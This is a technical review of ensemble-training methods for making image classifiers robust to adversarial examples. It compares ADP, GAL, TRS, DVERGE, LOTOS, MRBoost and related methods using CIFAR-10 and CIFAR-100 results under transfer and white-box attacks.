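Classifiers trained separately on the same data tend to fail on the same perturbed inputs, so pooling them adds little robustness. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024, *LOTOS*) tested ResNet-18 image classifiers on adversarial examples built using other networks. Robust accuracy was 16.1% for a single network, 16.4% for an ensemble of three and 17.0% for an ensemble of nine.

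Several training methods try to make an ensemble's members fail on different inputs. These methods can greatly improve robustness to transfer attacks, and in one test they raised robust accuracy from 0.1% to 76.1%. Most of that gain disappears under white-box attacks on the whole ensemble.

### The shared training objective

Most of these methods add a penalty for similarity to the ordinary training loss. For members F₁ to F_N, training minimises

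(1/N) · Σ CE(F_i(x), y) + λ · D(F₁, …, F_N)

on average over training images x with labels y. CE is the cross-entropy loss, and D is larger the more alike the members are. The weight λ sets how much accuracy the designer is willing to give up for diversity. At λ = 0 the members learn independently of one another. When D compares members in pairs, an ensemble of three needs three comparisons and an ensemble of nine needs 36.

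Every ensemble member should give the same correct answer on an unaltered image, so D cannot simply penalise agreement. The methods differ mainly in what they compare instead.

### Different wrong answers

Pang, Xu and colleagues introduced adaptive diversity promoting training, or ADP, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019). ADP leaves the probability of the correct class alone and pushes the members to spread the remainder differently over the wrong classes. For each member, it takes the vector of wrong-class probabilities and scales it to length 1. It then measures the volume V that the members' vectors span. The penalty is

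D = −α · H − β · log V²

where H is the entropy of the members' average prediction, and α and β are weights. Training therefore increases both V and H. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes, since otherwise the members would have almost nothing to disagree about.

For two members whose vectors have cosine similarity c, V² is 1 − c². For three members with the same similarity between every pair, V² is (1 − c)²(1 + 2c), which is 0.03 at c = 0.9, 0.5 at c = 0.5 and 1 at c = 0. Probabilities cannot be negative, so V reaches its maximum only if no two members assign any probability to the same wrong class.

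Such an ensemble can be right even when every member is wrong. Suppose that, under attack, three members each give a probability of 0.3 to the correct class, "cat", and 0.7 to a different wrong class ("truck", "deer" and "ship"). The average is 0.3 for "cat" and about 0.23 for each wrong class. But an attacker with access to all three members can defeat the average by pushing two of them towards the same wrong class.

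*Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) tests a variant that applies the diversity penalty only to images of random noise, where it encourages the ensemble's members to produce orthogonal raw scores.

### Different gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi's gradient alignment loss, or GAL, also from 2019, compares the directions in which an attacker would push the image. If g_i is the gradient of member i's loss with respect to the input, the penalty is

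D = log Σ exp( cos(g_i, g_j) )

with the sum running over all pairs of members. The exponential gives extra weight to the most similar pair. For three members, pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0 and 0 give a penalty of 1.50, while 0.3 for every pair gives 1.40, although the total similarity is the same.

GAL's penalty keeps falling as the members' gradients move past perpendicular towards opposite directions. With three members, it is lowest when every pair of gradients has a cosine of −0.5. If the three gradients are also equal in length, they sum to zero, so an attacker using the gradient of the members' summed loss has no direction to follow. This would be gradient masking, which doesn't guarantee that the ensemble is any more robust.

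*TRS* avoids rewarding opposite gradients by using the absolute value of the cosine. It also adds a smoothness term, for the reason given by its bound on transfer. For each pair of members the penalty is

D = λ_a · |cos(g_i, g_j)| + λ_b · max over x̂ of ( ‖g_i(x̂)‖ + ‖g_j(x̂)‖ )

where x̂ ranges over all images within an ℓ∞ distance δ of the training image. The second term looks for the nearby point where the two losses are steepest and flattens them there. On each training batch, six steps of projected gradient descent search for that point, and δ grows as training proceeds. The procedure has the same min-max form as adversarial training, except that the inner search maximises the length of the gradients instead of the loss.

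*PARL* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to hidden layers. Its pairwise adversarially robust loss compares the same layer in two members. For each member, it sums the gradients of the layer's outputs with respect to the input image, then it penalises the cosine similarity of the two sums. The penalty covers the first seven convolutional layers and all pairs of members. PARL uses the signed cosine, as GAL does, and has no smoothness term. The members vote on the answer.

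### Learning from the other members' weaknesses

DVERGE, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the training images instead of comparing the members' outputs or gradients.

1. Take a training image, say of a frog, and another image at random, say of a truck.
2. Alter the frog image within a fixed budget until one member's internal features for it resemble its features for the truck. To a person, the image still shows a frog.
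3. Train the other members to label the altered image "frog".
4. Repeat with each member in turn as the source of the altered images.

*TRS* describes this as a form of adversarial training across members. Each member learns to resist perturbations that exploit the others' weaknesses, but never trains on those that exploit its own. The ensemble is therefore protected only if no single perturbation can exploit different weaknesses in several members at once.

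### Results under transfer attack

*TRS* has the most extensive comparison of these methods. It uses each method to train ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks, a small 20-layer design. The figures for ADP, GAL and DVERGE come from these runs, which used the settings published for CIFAR-10, rather than from the papers that introduced them.

The transfer test used three ordinary ensembles, of three, five and eight members, as surrogates. Running 50-step PGD on each with two loss functions and three random starts gave 18 attempts per image, and the attack counted as successful if any of them fooled the target. These are the resulting accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, by ℓ∞ budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the usual budget of 8/255 is about 0.031.

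| Budget | No diversity term | ADP | GAL | DVERGE | TRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 88.3 | 91.9 | 86.7 |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 20.7 | 74.6 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 58.9 | 69.0 | 76.1 |
| 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 49.8 | 65.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 14.4 | 45.5 |
| 0.07 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 26.7 |

ADP improves robustness only at the smallest budget. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) included ADP as a test case; its rationale was that black-box attacks should fail if ADP's training reduces transfer between networks. In this test, such attacks succeeded almost every time at a budget of 0.02. GAL and DVERGE give large gains up to about the usual budget but very little at twice that. DVERGE does slightly better than TRS at 0.01 and has 5.2 points more clean accuracy, so the ranking depends on the budget.

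TRS is the most robust at every larger budget, but its clean accuracy is 7.4 points below that of the ordinary ensemble. This gap is close to the average loss of clean accuracy that Bunzel measured for robust single models on CIFAR-10.

The number and variety of attempts greatly affect the results of a transfer test. *TRS* also reports three transfer attacks that are more elaborate, each using one surrogate ensemble, at a budget of 0.05. Against these, GAL kept 29% to 36% accuracy and DVERGE kept 32% to 38%, more than twice what each kept against the 18 plain attempts. TRS kept 45% to 50%, about the same as it did against the plain attempts.

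Alam and colleagues obtained a similar ranking with a single surrogate ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks, on 1,000 test images. Under PGD with a budget of 0.07, accuracy was 1.6% for an ordinary ensemble, 3.1% for ADP, 7.6% for GAL, 9.7% for DVERGE and 15.7% for PARL. PARL's clean accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 93.1% for the ordinary ensemble. Random guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so even PARL gave little protection, although 0.07 is a severe test at more than twice the usual budget.

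On CIFAR-100, PARL's accuracy under the same attack was 21.5%, compared with 5.4% for the ordinary ensemble, but its clean accuracy was 3.4 points lower. Restricting the penalty to the first three layers recovered 1.4 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but substantially reduced robustness.

### Results under white-box attack

In the white-box test, the attacker runs PGD on the ensemble itself. The next table gives percentage accuracies from *TRS* for the same CIFAR-10 ensembles. The single-step attack is the fast gradient sign method.

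| Ensemble | 1 step, 0.02 | 50 steps, 0.02 | 1,000 steps, 0.02 | 50 steps, 0.01 | 1,000 steps, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 2.9 |
| GAL | 19.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| DVERGE | 63.8 | 10.5 | 8.8 | 37.1 | 35.7 |
| TRS | 44.2 | 15.1 | 14.5 | 50.5 | 50.2 |

At a budget of 0.02, GAL's accuracy falls from 58.9% under transfer attack to 0.3% under the longest white-box attack. DVERGE falls from 69.0% to 8.8%, and TRS from 76.1% to 14.5%. The diversity terms have made the ensembles' weaknesses different from those of ordinary networks, which the surrogates' examples exploit, but have removed few of the ensembles' weaknesses.

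The transfer results may also depend on the attacker not knowing how the target was trained. All the surrogates had ordinary training, but an attacker who knew that the target used GAL could train surrogates with GAL too. Those surrogates would probably share more of the target's weaknesses.

*TRS* attributes the higher white-box results originally reported for ADP and GAL to attacks with too few steps. The effect is clearest for ADP, whose accuracy at a budget of 0.02 falls from 58.8% after one step to 0.1% after 50. Even at 0.01, increasing the number of steps from 50 to 1,000 cuts its accuracy by two thirds. The accuracy of TRS hardly changes with more steps, and it is 48.8% at 0.01 under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Its modest white-box gain therefore seems real, at least against these attacks.

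DVERGE is more robust than TRS under the single-step attack but less robust under every longer PGD attack. TRS's developers plotted the two ensembles' decision boundaries around test images and found that DVERGE was especially robust along the gradient direction, the only direction used by a single-step attack. TRS's robustness was more even across directions.

Results on the other datasets vary with the dataset's difficulty. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, TRS had 85.1% accuracy under 50-step PGD at a budget of 0.15, compared with 28.8% for DVERGE and 0.6% for GAL. DVERGE and GAL had done much better under transfer attack at the same budget, with 97.4% and 77.0% respectively. On CIFAR-100, TRS had only 23.0% accuracy at a budget of 0.01 and 5.3% at 0.02, still the best of the four.

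Alam and colleagues found that PARL had only a marginal white-box advantage over the other ensembles on CIFAR-10, and they describe its white-box robustness as "still quite low". They had expected this because PARL is meant to diversify the members' weaknesses, not eliminate them. They suggest adding adversarial training.

### How much smoothness contributes

TRS combines a gradient-similarity term with a smoothness term, and its developers also trained ensembles with each term alone. Under 50-step PGD with a perturbation size of 0.02 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0.0% with the gradient-similarity term alone, 13.8% with the smoothness term alone, and 15.1% with both. On MNIST at 0.15, the figures were 0.0%, 80.7% and 85.1%. Smoothness accounts for nearly all of the white-box gain, and the gradient-similarity term adds a few points when combined with it.

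The gradient-similarity ensemble also shows how diversity training can make an ensemble look robust under a weak test. It kept 35.0% accuracy against a single step of size 0.04, but 0.0% against 50 steps at a budget of 0.01. The single-step attack had four times the budget and should have done more damage, so the 35.0% reflects a poor attack. GAL, which also penalises gradient similarity, did not achieve its immediate aim, because adversarial examples still transferred readily between its members. They transferred much less between members trained with DVERGE or TRS.

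The search for the steepest nearby point is important to the smoothness term. Penalising the gradients only at the training images cut white-box accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.5% to 15.7% at 0.01, and from 15.1% to 0.5% at 0.02. On MNIST at 0.15, accuracy was 70.1% with one search step, 85.1% with six and 85.5% with twenty, so a longer search would hardly have helped.

This search makes training slow. On a single consumer graphics card, an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ADP, 139 with GAL, 350 with DVERGE and 1,292 with TRS. At those rates, 200 epochs take under two hours with ADP and about three days with TRS.

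These experiments do not show how much of the benefit comes from using an ensemble, because smoothing also makes a single network more robust and the comparison does not include a single network trained with the smoothness term. The small gain of 1.3 points from gradient diversity on CIFAR-10 is the clearest measure of how much making the members differ adds to white-box robustness.

### Diversity by layer under Lipschitz limits

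LOTOS also combines smoothness with diversity, but imposes both on individual layers. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, and a linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. Clipping every layer's spectral norm to 1 therefore limits how much a small perturbation can change the output.

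Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues conjectured that clipping makes adversarial examples transfer more easily between ensemble members. They prove that if two models' losses are both L-Lipschitz, an attack within budget ε can change the gap between their average losses by at most 2Lε, because each loss can change by at most Lε. A small L therefore makes the models respond similarly, but the bound also holds when both models resist the attack, so it doesn't prove the conjecture. Experiments on ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks support it. As the researchers tightened the clipping, each network became more robust, but a larger share of the attacks that fooled one network also fooled another.

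This can be consistent with *TRS*, whose bound on transfer falls as models become smoother, because the two papers define transfer differently. Both count the images on which an attack fools both models, but *TRS* divides by all images, while LOTOS divides by the images on which the attack fools the first model. Suppose an attack fools model A on 80 images out of 100, and 56 of these also fool model B. After smoothing, it fools A on 40 images, and 36 of these also fool B. Transfer has fallen from 56% to 36% by the *TRS* definition and risen from 70% to 90% by the LOTOS definition.

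To counter the rise, LOTOS adds a penalty on matching layers of different members. Let A and B be two such layers, and let v_A and v_B be the input directions that each stretches most. The penalty for the pair is

max(0, ‖A v_B‖ − m) + max(0, ‖B v_A‖ − m)

where m is the length that the designer allows. With clipping at 1, a layer turns its own favourite direction into an output of length 1. The penalty makes the other member's layer respond weakly to that direction, so a perturbation that strongly affects one member should affect the other less.

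A theorem in the paper limits a layer's response to directions other than the first, for convolutional layers with one input and one output channel. The limit is loose for small images. For a 3 × 3 filter with a squared norm of 0.5 and a 32 × 32 image, it exceeds 1, the limit that clipping already guarantees, from the ninth of 1,024 directions onwards. The practical case for penalising only one direction comes from experiments, where penalising 15 instead reduced transfer by less than one point. Penalising only the first layer of each network worked about as well as penalising every layer, and it also allows LOTOS to combine networks with different architectures.

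In the main test, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used 50-step PGD to generate adversarial examples on separately trained single networks, then tested them on ensembles of three. They counted only images that the ensemble had classified correctly before the attack, so the figures are not comparable with those from *TRS*. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 ensembles had robust accuracies of 30.3% with ordinary training, 35.2% with clipping and 36.3% with LOTOS. For a second architecture, deep layer aggregation, the corresponding figures were 26.7%, 32.8% and 34.5%. Clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point in both cases.

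The paper's headline gain of six points is the difference between ordinary training and LOTOS. For ResNet-18, 4.9 of those points come from clipping, which makes each network more robust by itself, and only 1.1 from diversity. Diversity contributed much more in the experiment on ensemble size with which this section began:

| Members | Ordinary | Clipped | LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1% | 26.2% | – |
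| 3 | 16.4% | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| 9 | 17.0% | 27.5% | 45.1% |

Going from three members to nine added 12.9 points with LOTOS and about one point or less without it. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that diversity is what makes extra members useful, though only against transfer attacks. The paper's white-box attacks target one member at a time to measure how well its adversarial examples transfer to the others, and do not search for a global adversarial example.

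The same paper also tests TRS independently and gets weaker results than the original. With the default settings, a TRS ensemble of ResNet-18 networks had a robust accuracy of 30.8% on CIFAR-10 and 12.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 30.3% and 15.2% for ordinary training. With deep layer aggregation, TRS raised robust accuracy by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.7 on CIFAR-100. The ResNet-18 ensemble's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.4%, compared with 86.7% in *TRS*, which suggests that settings chosen for the smaller ResNet-20 smoothed the larger networks much less. Adding LOTOS to TRS raised its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 41.5% but lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points. On CIFAR-100, the combination reached 20.7%, but clean accuracy fell by 6 points.

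*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, December 2025), a doctoral thesis, includes LOTOS in a wider study of how to remove the influence of particular training data from a model. The thesis's unlearning method benefits when adversarial examples transfer from the original model to a retrained one. The chapter on ensembles repeats the main LOTOS results unchanged. It also reports that LOTOS improves DVERGE and helps against random noise as well as attacks.

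The thesis also helps to explain why clipping has a limited effect on standard networks. In these networks, batch normalisation layers rescale the output of the layer before them, and the thesis finds that they stretch their inputs more when that layer is clipped. Even if every convolutional layer in a ResNet-18 is clipped to 1, a convolutional layer and the batch normalisation layer after it can therefore together stretch their inputs by much more than 1. On CIFAR-10, clipping raised the accuracy of one network with batch normalisation under PGD from 22.2% to 24.5%. A clipped network without batch normalisation reached 41.4%, but its clean accuracy was 92.1% instead of 95.3%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues likewise found that LOTOS helped more in networks without these layers.

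### Adding adversarial training

Adversarial training makes each member more robust to attacks on itself, which diversity training does not do directly. The developers of TRS adversarially trained an ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks, with a training budget of 0.03, and tested it on CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly before the attack. Under 50-step white-box PGD at 0.02, it still classified 76.1% of them correctly. TRS without adversarial training classified 15.1% of all test images correctly under attack, which is at most 17% of those it had classified correctly before. This comparison ignores any difference in clean accuracy, but even if adversarial training had lowered it to 50%, the ensemble would still have classified 38% of all images correctly under attack.

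Adding the TRS penalty to adversarial training raised accuracy from 76.1% to 76.6%. It also raised accuracy from 88.4% to 90.7% at a budget of 0.01, but lowered it from 60.0% to 58.0% under a single-step attack of size 0.04.

LOTOS also adds little robustness once the members are adversarially trained. Under transfer attack on CIFAR-10, it raised the robust accuracy of three adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks from 60.1% to 61.7%, and that of three deep layer aggregation networks from 59.6% to 62.7%. Clipping alone accounted for about half of each gain, and the results varied by around one point between runs.

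## Benchmark tests of ensembles with adversarially trained members

Besides training members to differ, researchers have tried several ways of combining adversarially trained members, including majority votes, rules for dividing adversarial examples among members during training, boosting, and using the most confident member's prediction. These methods usually gain a few percentage points over a single member or a simpler ensemble. It is much less clear that they beat one larger network.

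### A vote among separately hardened networks

The simplest approach is to train several networks separately and combine their predictions by majority vote. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) tested this with three CIFAR-10 networks, each adversarially trained with a different method. The first used the original PGD method. The second used TRADES, which trains on clean images and penalises any change in the output under attack, and the third used MART, which gives extra weight to images that the network tends to get wrong. At a budget of 0.03, the majority vote had a robust accuracy of 57.3%, compared with 54.9% for MART, the best single network, 54.1% for TRADES and 46.9% for PGD.

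A vote has no useful gradient for an attack to follow, because a tiny change to the image usually leaves every member's vote unchanged. Attackers therefore usually target the sum of the members' raw scores instead. When Devvrit and colleagues ran AutoAttack this way, the vote kept 65.2% accuracy. They then designed an attack for the vote itself. At each step, it perturbs the image to fool whichever member is least confident among those that still give the correct answer. This attack produced the 57.3% accuracy figure. They used only AutoAttack's two versions of Auto-PGD, because FAB and Square Attack had added just one success on a sample of 1,000 images.

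The choice of combiner made a bigger difference than the 2.5-point gain. Summing the same three networks' raw scores gave a robust accuracy of 51.9%, lower than TRADES or MART alone. On adversarial images made against the summed ensemble, TRADES and MART were each right about two thirds of the time, but the PGD-trained network was right on only 48.8%. Its wrong scores were often large enough to outweigh the other two networks' scores, which cannot happen in a vote. Summing did better than voting when the networks were similar, with three TRADES networks that differed only in their random starting weights reaching 56.4% by summing and 54.9% by voting.

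Members trained with different objectives were vulnerable to different perturbations. The perturbations that PGD found for two TRADES networks had an average cosine similarity of 0.49, compared with 0.20 for a TRADES network and a PGD-trained one. Replacing one of three TRADES networks with the PGD-trained network raised the vote's accuracy from 54.9% to 56.0%, even though the PGD-trained network was seven points less robust by itself.

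Devvrit and colleagues also tested all 35 trios from a pool of seven adversarially trained networks. The best trio reached 59.8%, but one of its members reached 57.6% alone. Without that member, the best trio reached 59.2%, 4.3 points above the best remaining network. Voting helped most when the members were about equally robust. Both trios were chosen by their test results, so their scores may be slightly too high.

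### Promoting and demoting

*Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2021) coordinates the training of the ensemble's members, which a vote leaves unchanged. Each member undergoes ordinary adversarial training on its own adversarial examples and is also trained on the other members' examples. If it currently classifies one of those correctly, training reinforces the prediction (promoting). If it classifies the example incorrectly, training pushes it towards giving every class the same probability (demoting).

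Demoting keeps a wrong member from outweighing a correct one. Suppose member A gives an attacked picture of a cat a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", while member B gives 0.1 and 0.9. The average favours "dog" by 0.65 to 0.35. If B is demoted, so that it gives each of the ten classes 0.1, the average favours "cat" by 0.35 to 0.25.

In practice, each member does some of both. If p is the probability it gives to the correct class of another member's example, the example adds

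p · CE − (1 − p) · H

to its loss, where CE is the cross-entropy loss and H is the entropy of the member's output. A large p makes this mostly promoting and a small p mostly demoting.

Bui and colleagues compared their method with joint adversarial training, which treats the whole ensemble as one network and trains it on global adversarial examples. These are the robust accuracies for ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

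| Attack | One network | Three, joint training | Three, ADP with adversarial training | Three, promoting and demoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250-step PGD | 41.4% | 43.8% | 45.1% | 48.6% |
| AutoAttack | 16.1% | 18.4% | 17.6% | 20.8% |

The lead over joint training falls from 4.8 points under PGD to 2.4 under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack test used 1,000 images, so each of its figures has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The drop of 25 points or more from PGD to AutoAttack is unusually large, and it affects the single network as much as the ensembles.

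A further test on plain convolutional networks separates the effect of promoting and demoting from that of the rest of the training. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, one network scored 25.1% and three with joint training scored 25.5%. Three networks that each trained on their own adversarial examples, with neither operation, scored 31.5%, and adding both operations raised this only to 31.9%. On CIFAR-100, at a budget of 0.01, the four scores were 15.3%, 15.8%, 26.1% and 25.9%, in the same order. Almost all the benefit came from training each member on its own adversarial examples. The two operations had seemed more useful under PGD, where they raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.5% to 46.8%.

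The same study gives direct evidence that low transfer between members is not enough to make an ensemble robust. In two-member ensembles, adversarial examples transferred less between members trained with ADP than between members trained by promoting and demoting, yet the ADP ensemble was less robust under PGD (42.9% against 45.5%). The ADP members kept only 31% to 33% accuracy when attacked directly, compared with about 41.5% for members trained by the other method. Bui and colleagues conclude that an ensemble cannot withstand white-box attacks unless its members can withstand direct attacks.

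Demoting can also destroy robustness. With promoting switched off and demoting five times as strong, a two-member ensemble's clean accuracy rose from 76% to 86%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.2%. Bui and colleagues suggest using this version to detect attacks, since its members' predictions become uncertain on adversarial examples. Their detection tests used only standard attacks, none of which was designed to keep the ensemble's output confident.

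### Margin boosting

Boosting trains members one after another, so that each new member can correct the mistakes of the earlier ones. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies boosting to adversarial examples using the margin of the ensemble's vote. The margin is the share of votes for the correct class minus the largest share for any other class. If three of five members vote "cat" and two vote "dog" for a picture of a cat, the margin is 0.2. The minimum robust margin is the smallest margin over all training images and all allowed perturbations. If it is positive, no allowed perturbation can make the ensemble misclassify a training image.

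MRBoost looks for the ensemble with the largest minimum robust margin. Such an ensemble provably classifies every perturbed training image correctly if and only if, for any weighting of the perturbed images and their wrong labels, some available classifier chooses the correct label more often than the wrong one by at least a fixed amount. With two classes, this means an accuracy slightly above 50%. No boosting method can guarantee the same result under a weaker condition.

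The theorem covers training images only and does not say how many members the ensemble needs. A second theorem shows that an ensemble of T members comes within

3 · | log(nKV) | / √T

of the best possible margin, where n is the number of training images, K is the number of classes and V is the volume of the set of allowed perturbations. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the numerator is about 25,000. Margins lie between −1 and 1, so the bound becomes informative only with more than 100 million members.

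The practical version of MRBoost for neural networks is much simpler. In each round, the new member starts from the previous member's parameters and trains on images produced by a PGD attack on the existing members and the new one together. Its loss is cross-entropy plus a term that pushes down the scores of wrong classes.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the first ResNet-18 member had a clean accuracy of 81.3% and an accuracy of 51.9% under 20-step PGD. Two members reached 85.0% and 53.0%, and five reached 86.2% and 54.4%. Going from one member to five therefore raised clean accuracy about twice as much as robust accuracy. Five members trained by an earlier robust boosting method reached 82.8% and 53.3%. Zhang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on the boosted ensembles. For most single networks in their study, accuracy was three to five points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and for one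 training method it was lower by 15 points or more.

### Letting the most confident member answer

A vote is wrong whenever most members are wrong, even if one of them has the right answer. In *Synergy-of-Experts* (2022), Cui, Zhang and colleagues try to find that member. Each network has a second output that estimates how much probability the network has given to the correct class, and the ensemble uses only the answer from the member with the highest estimate.

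They argue that an ideal version of this rule, which always picks the member with the lowest loss on the true label, is at least as accurate as a vote. This holds for two classes but can fail for more. Suppose two members each give the correct class a probability of 0.4 and two wrong classes 0.3 each, while a third member gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55. The rule picks the third member, which has the lowest loss but is wrong, while the vote is right.

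Training has two phases. In the first, PGD attacks each member separately, and each adversarial example mainly trains the member that already handles it best, so members can specialise instead of all learning the same cases. The second phase attacks the whole ensemble, because some perturbations fool every member without being the worst case for any one of them. Each step of these attacks targets the most confident member, which may change as the image changes.

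Cui and colleagues tested ensembles of ResNet-20 networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with every ensemble adversarially trained at the budget used to test it. At a budget of 0.03, Synergy-of-Experts kept 47.8% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 41.1% for DVERGE and 40.8% for ADP. They also designed two adaptive attacks on the confidence estimates that Synergy-of-Experts uses to choose which member answers. One lowers the chosen member's estimate, and the other tries to make a member confident when it is wrong. The stronger attack reduced accuracy to 45.6%, which is 4.5 points above DVERGE's accuracy under PGD. At 0.06, however, it reduced accuracy to 22.1%, below ADP's 23.4%, though ADP's clean accuracy was ten points lower.

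The paper's main white-box results do not include AutoAttack. Deng and Mu later ran AutoAttack on an eight-member version at 8/255, but with the standard combiners instead of the confidence rule. Accuracy was 32.7% with averaging and 18.4% with the maximum combiner.

### How iGAT distributes global adversarial examples

Interactive global adversarial training, or iGAT, is Deng and Mu's method for improving an existing ensemble. It combines attacks on the whole ensemble with specialised training for each member:

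1. Train an ensemble by an existing method, or take one that is already trained.
2. Use PGD to find global adversarial examples.
3. For each example, rank the members by the probability they give to the correct class.
4. Assign the example to one member by a lottery that favours the higher ranks, and train that member on it.
5. Add a penalty for confident mistakes on any image that the ensemble gets wrong.

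In an ensemble of N members, the member ranked r receives the example with probability

2^(N − r) / (2^N − 1)

Suppose that three members give an attacked frog picture probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for "frog". Their chances of receiving the picture are then 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 respectively. Only the ranking matters, so 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32 would give the same chances. With eight members, the top-ranked one receives the picture about half the time and the lowest-ranked one about once in 255 draws.

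The lottery tends to give an example to the member that already handles it best. This is meant to strengthen each member's areas of competence, because Deng and Mu's theorem requires each member to be reliably right on some of the hard cases. The lottery's randomness makes it less sensitive to errors than always choosing the top-ranked member.

The penalty is −log(1 − q), where q is the highest probability that any member gives to a wrong class. It is 0.7 when q is 0.5, 2.3 when q is 0.9 and 4.6 when q is 0.99, so it is largest for confident mistakes. As printed, the formula takes the highest probability for any class, including the correct one, so it could also penalise a member that is confidently right when the other members outweigh it.

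### What iGAT gained

Deng and Mu added iGAT to ADP, DVERGE, Synergy-of-Experts and CLDL, a method that diversifies both the members' predictions and their loss gradients. Each ensemble had eight ResNet-20 members, and each figure is an average over five runs. The starting ensembles had evidently had adversarial training already, since ADP without it has almost no white-box robustness even at smaller budgets. These are the AutoAttack results at 8/255 with the average combiner:

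| Dataset | Starting method | Original | With iGAT | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ADP | 35.53% | 40.36% | +4.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | DVERGE | 39.20% | 39.48% | +0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Synergy-of-Experts | 32.68% | 34.50% | +1.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | CLDL | 37.04% | 37.14% | +0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | ADP | 17.37% | 17.88% | +0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | DVERGE | 17.27% | 18.59% | +1.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | Synergy-of-Experts | 15.90% | 16.16% | +0.26 |
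| CIFAR-100 | CLDL | 15.52% | 14.36% | −1.16 |

The average change is one point and the median is 0.4 points. The tables do not report how much the five runs varied, so the smallest changes may be noise. The exception is ADP on CIFAR-10, which gained four to just over five points at every budget from 2/255 to 10/255. Its clean accuracy also rose, from 82.1% to 85.0%.

The largest improvement advertised in the paper, 17%, is a relative gain. It comes from ADP on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, where accuracy rose from 39.63% to 46.27%, a gain of 6.6 percentage points, or 16.75% of the starting accuracy. When the starting accuracy is low, even a small absolute gain can be a large relative one. With the maximum combiner, CLDL's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 rose from 4.51% to 5.20%, a relative gain of 15.3% but only 0.7 percentage points.

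Under AutoAttack, the maximum combiner was less robust than averaging for every method, sometimes by a wide margin. CLDL on CIFAR-10 fell from 37.0% with averaging to 15.3% with the maximum. Under PGD, the difference was only six points, so testing without AutoAttack would have hidden most of the weakness.

Deng and Mu also removed or replaced parts of iGAT to see how much each contributed. They did this for ADP on CIFAR-10, under PGD:

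| Version | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ADP without iGAT | 82.14% | 39.63% |
| Lottery favours the lowest-ranked members | 82.45% | 41.31% |
| No penalty for confident mistakes | 83.45% | 42.32% |
| Random assignment | 83.05% | 42.60% |
| Always the top-ranked member | 83.51% | 44.21% |
| Full iGAT | 84.96% | 46.25% |

With random assignment, the global examples and the penalty together add about three points. Replacing random assignment with the lottery adds another 3.7. These figures support the design, but only for the starting method that gained most from it, and only under PGD. The comparison also omits two useful controls: training every member on all the global examples, and training ADP for longer without iGAT.

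The link to the theorem is weaker than the ablations suggest, and although the lottery may work well, the theorem does not explain why. As a rough check on the theorem's acceptability condition, Deng and Mu measured how the members performed on global adversarial examples. With iGAT, ADP's members classified 46.0% of them correctly, up from 41.9%. But 43.6% of those correct answers had scores below 0.5, too low to meet the condition, so the members met it on only about 26% of the examples, short of the required 42.5%. Members met it on about 38% of the examples for DVERGE with iGAT and 26% for CLDL.

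### Comparisons with one larger network

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many parameters as one member and takes about five times as much computation to classify an image. Larger single networks tend to be more robust, so an ensemble can beat its members simply because it is bigger. A fair test would compare the ensemble with a single network of the same total size, trained with the same amount of computation and an equally good recipe, and would use the same attack on both. None of these studies meets all of those conditions.

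Devvrit and colleagues compare their votes only with the individual members, and Cui and colleagues include only ensembles in their white-box comparison. Bui and colleagues include one ResNet-20, a third of the size of their three-member ensemble. They also report that an epoch took 109 seconds for the single network, 319 for three networks with joint training, and 546 with promoting and demoting, about five times as long as for the single network.

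Zhang and colleagues come closest to a test at equal size, with a ResNet-152 that has slightly more parameters than their five boosted ResNet-18 networks. They also trained several single networks to test their new loss, including WideResNet-34-10, a wide network with about 46 million parameters. These are the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
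| One ResNet-18 | 11 million | 82.06% | 50.95% |
| Five ResNet-18s, joint training | 56 million | 82.61% | 51.73% |
| One ResNet-152 | 58 million | 82.67% | 52.32% |
| Five ResNet-18s, MRBoost | 56 million | 86.16% | 54.42% |
| One WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | 86.31% | 54.12% |
| One WideResNet-34-10, new loss | 46 million | 85.56% | 55.40% |

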